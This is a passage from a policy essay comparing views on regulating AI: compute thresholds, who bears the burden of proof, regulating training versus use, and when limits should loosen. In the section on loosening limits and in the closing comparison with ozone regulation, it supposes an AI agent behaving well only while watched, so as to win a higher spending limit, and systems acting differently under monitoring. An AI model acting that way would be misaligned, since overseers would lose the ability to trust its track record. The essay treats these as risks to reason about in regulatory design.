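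Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The EU AI Act presumes that models have high-impact capabilities starting at 10^25, and California's SB 53 applies above 10^26. All of these thresholds are measured in training operations, but Scher and colleagues would ban training at a hundredth of the scale at which California requires developers to publish information and report incidents. They defend the low figure by saying that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". They think setting it too high would be far more harmful than setting it too low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 operations, about four times their limit.

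A fixed limit would also become looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, 10^24 operations would achieve what today takes about 2.4 × 10^26 (3^5 times as many). So they also want to restrict research on such algorithms.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from the same trend. Because training keeps getting cheaper and the necessary knowledge is widespread, they expect that enforcing limits on who can build powerful AI would take "increasingly draconian measures". They prefer to strengthen society's defenses against harmful uses, for instance by filtering phishing emails instead of trying to build a model that never writes them. Both sides could use the same definition of training compute and still disagree, and measuring it better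 would do little to change that.

### Who has to prove what

When nobody knows how often an agent causes harm, the rule depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If the purchasing agent's maker had to show that fewer than 1 order in 10,000 was harmful, it would need about 30,000 harmless orders in a row to be 95 percent confident. One laboratory placing 1,000 orders a year would take 30 years to supply that evidence, but a maker with 100 such customers could collect it in under four months. If the regulator instead had to show that the rate was higher, the agent would buy chemicals without review in the meantime.

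Scher and colleagues put the burden of proving superintelligence safe on those who want to build it. They cite a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, because the nuclear industry and other fields take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely that would kill far fewer people.

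Narayanan and Kapoor think the government must justify any restriction, and that a liberal democracy should not limit anyone's freedom because of a disputed belief that others could reasonably refuse to share. In their 2026 essay, they add that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it targets harms that haven't happened yet, falls on people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An approval requirement for dangerous purchases would need some extra justification if no such purchase had yet caused harm. A licensing scheme for all new models, imposed by emergency order, would need far more. As a cautionary example, they cite encryption software. The US government restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Officials and courts later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online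 banking.

Their principle is less decisive when a technology puts bystanders at risk. Allowing a dangerous system also rests on a disputed belief, since the people it might harm could reasonably reject the claim that it is safe enough. Deciding not to regulate therefore needs a justification too, and whether to regulate depends on the size of the risk, which the two sides disagree about.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity. This would give regulators a better chance of meeting a burden of proof later, but it assumes they will still have time to act once they can meet it.

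### Training and use inside the company

The purchasing agent's maker will train it, test it and perhaps buy its own office supplies with it before any laboratory examines it. A legal definition may accurately describe the agent at each stage, but legislators still have to decide at which stage their rules begin to apply.

Scher and colleagues would apply limits before training, arguing that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". Once such a system exists, governments have to restrict running it as well as training others, which requires more invasive measures. The system might also help its developer get around hardware limits by finding more efficient algorithms.

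Narayanan and Kapoor approve of regulators' "emphasis on AI use over development", with exceptions such as transparency requirements. This follows from their view of AI as a tool that people and organizations use for their own ends. Whether an ability is harmful depends on how somebody uses it, which a developer often can't know in advance.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against limiting rules to released products, because it happened during an internal test, and a law that applied only after release would not have covered it. A deflationist can accept this argument, because it requires only that a system can cause damage before release.

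In their joint statement, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters agree that independent auditors should evaluate systems both during and after training. They also agree that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, although they disagree about how likely it is. So people with very different expectations can support requiring developers to disclose what happens inside their companies. This agreement does not settle whether a regulator who reads an alarming disclosure should be able to stop the training.

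### When limits should loosen

The laboratory might raise its agent's approval threshold from $1,000 to $10,000 after a year without a bad order. Narayanan and Kapoor describe adoption in roughly this way, saying that a system has to show "reliable performance in less critical contexts" before it gets access to consequential decisions.

A regulator who suspects that the agent has goals will give that year less weight. An agent that wanted a higher limit would have a reason to order carefully until it got one, much as a system may behave better when it recognizes a test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems can deceive people but treat deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internals and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. Their case for relying on a track record therefore depends partly on how well developers can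 detect deception.

Scher and colleagues want much more before anyone loosens the limits. Their possible conditions include an alignment research field with a record of success over several years, established agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They think this could take decades. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power, so the limits could remain even after researchers learned to control what AI systems aim at.

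The *AI 2027* forecasters favor stricter limits now, but they might eventually allow AI more autonomy than Narayanan and Kapoor would. In a footnote to the joint statement, the forecasters say that it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems after people have rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that humans will still control AI systems and decide how to use them in the long run. Proof that a system has good goals removes much of the reason for a limit if the danger lies mainly in those goals, but it matters much less if the danger lies in how people use AI to gain power over one another.

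### Setting numbers before the argument ends

Lawmakers routinely set thresholds while people disagree about the reasons for them. Sunstein describes how the seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission faced a choice between punishing criminals as they deserve and deterring crime. They couldn't agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness and lacked evidence on how small changes in sentences affect crime, so they based their guidelines mainly on the average past sentence and gave specific reasons for departing from it. A regulator of AI purchasing agents could similarly start with the amount employers usually let a new employee spend without a signature. This would carry over any mistakes in existing practice, as Sunstein warns the sentencing guidelines may have done.

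Air pollution law is a closer precedent because regulators also have to decide how much risk to accept. The US Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits on common pollutants that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Congress left the numbers to the agency, which set the eight-hour limit for ozone at 0.08 parts per million in 1997 and lowered it to 0.075 in 2008 and 0.070 in 2015. Scientists, companies and states argued throughout about whether the limits were too strict or too lax. The Act requires a review of the standards every five years, so nobody had to treat these numbers as final.

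A legislature could give an AI regulator the same kind of instruction, along with an initial threshold and a date for reviewing it. The comparison works best for ordinary mistakes, which regulators can count much as health researchers count hospital admissions on high- and low-ozone days. It is less helpful for disguised harm, because an AI system might behave differently when monitored, and ozone doesn't. After five years, the first regulator could cite a clean record of chemical orders as proof that review was unnecessary, and the second could reply that he had expected a clean record.
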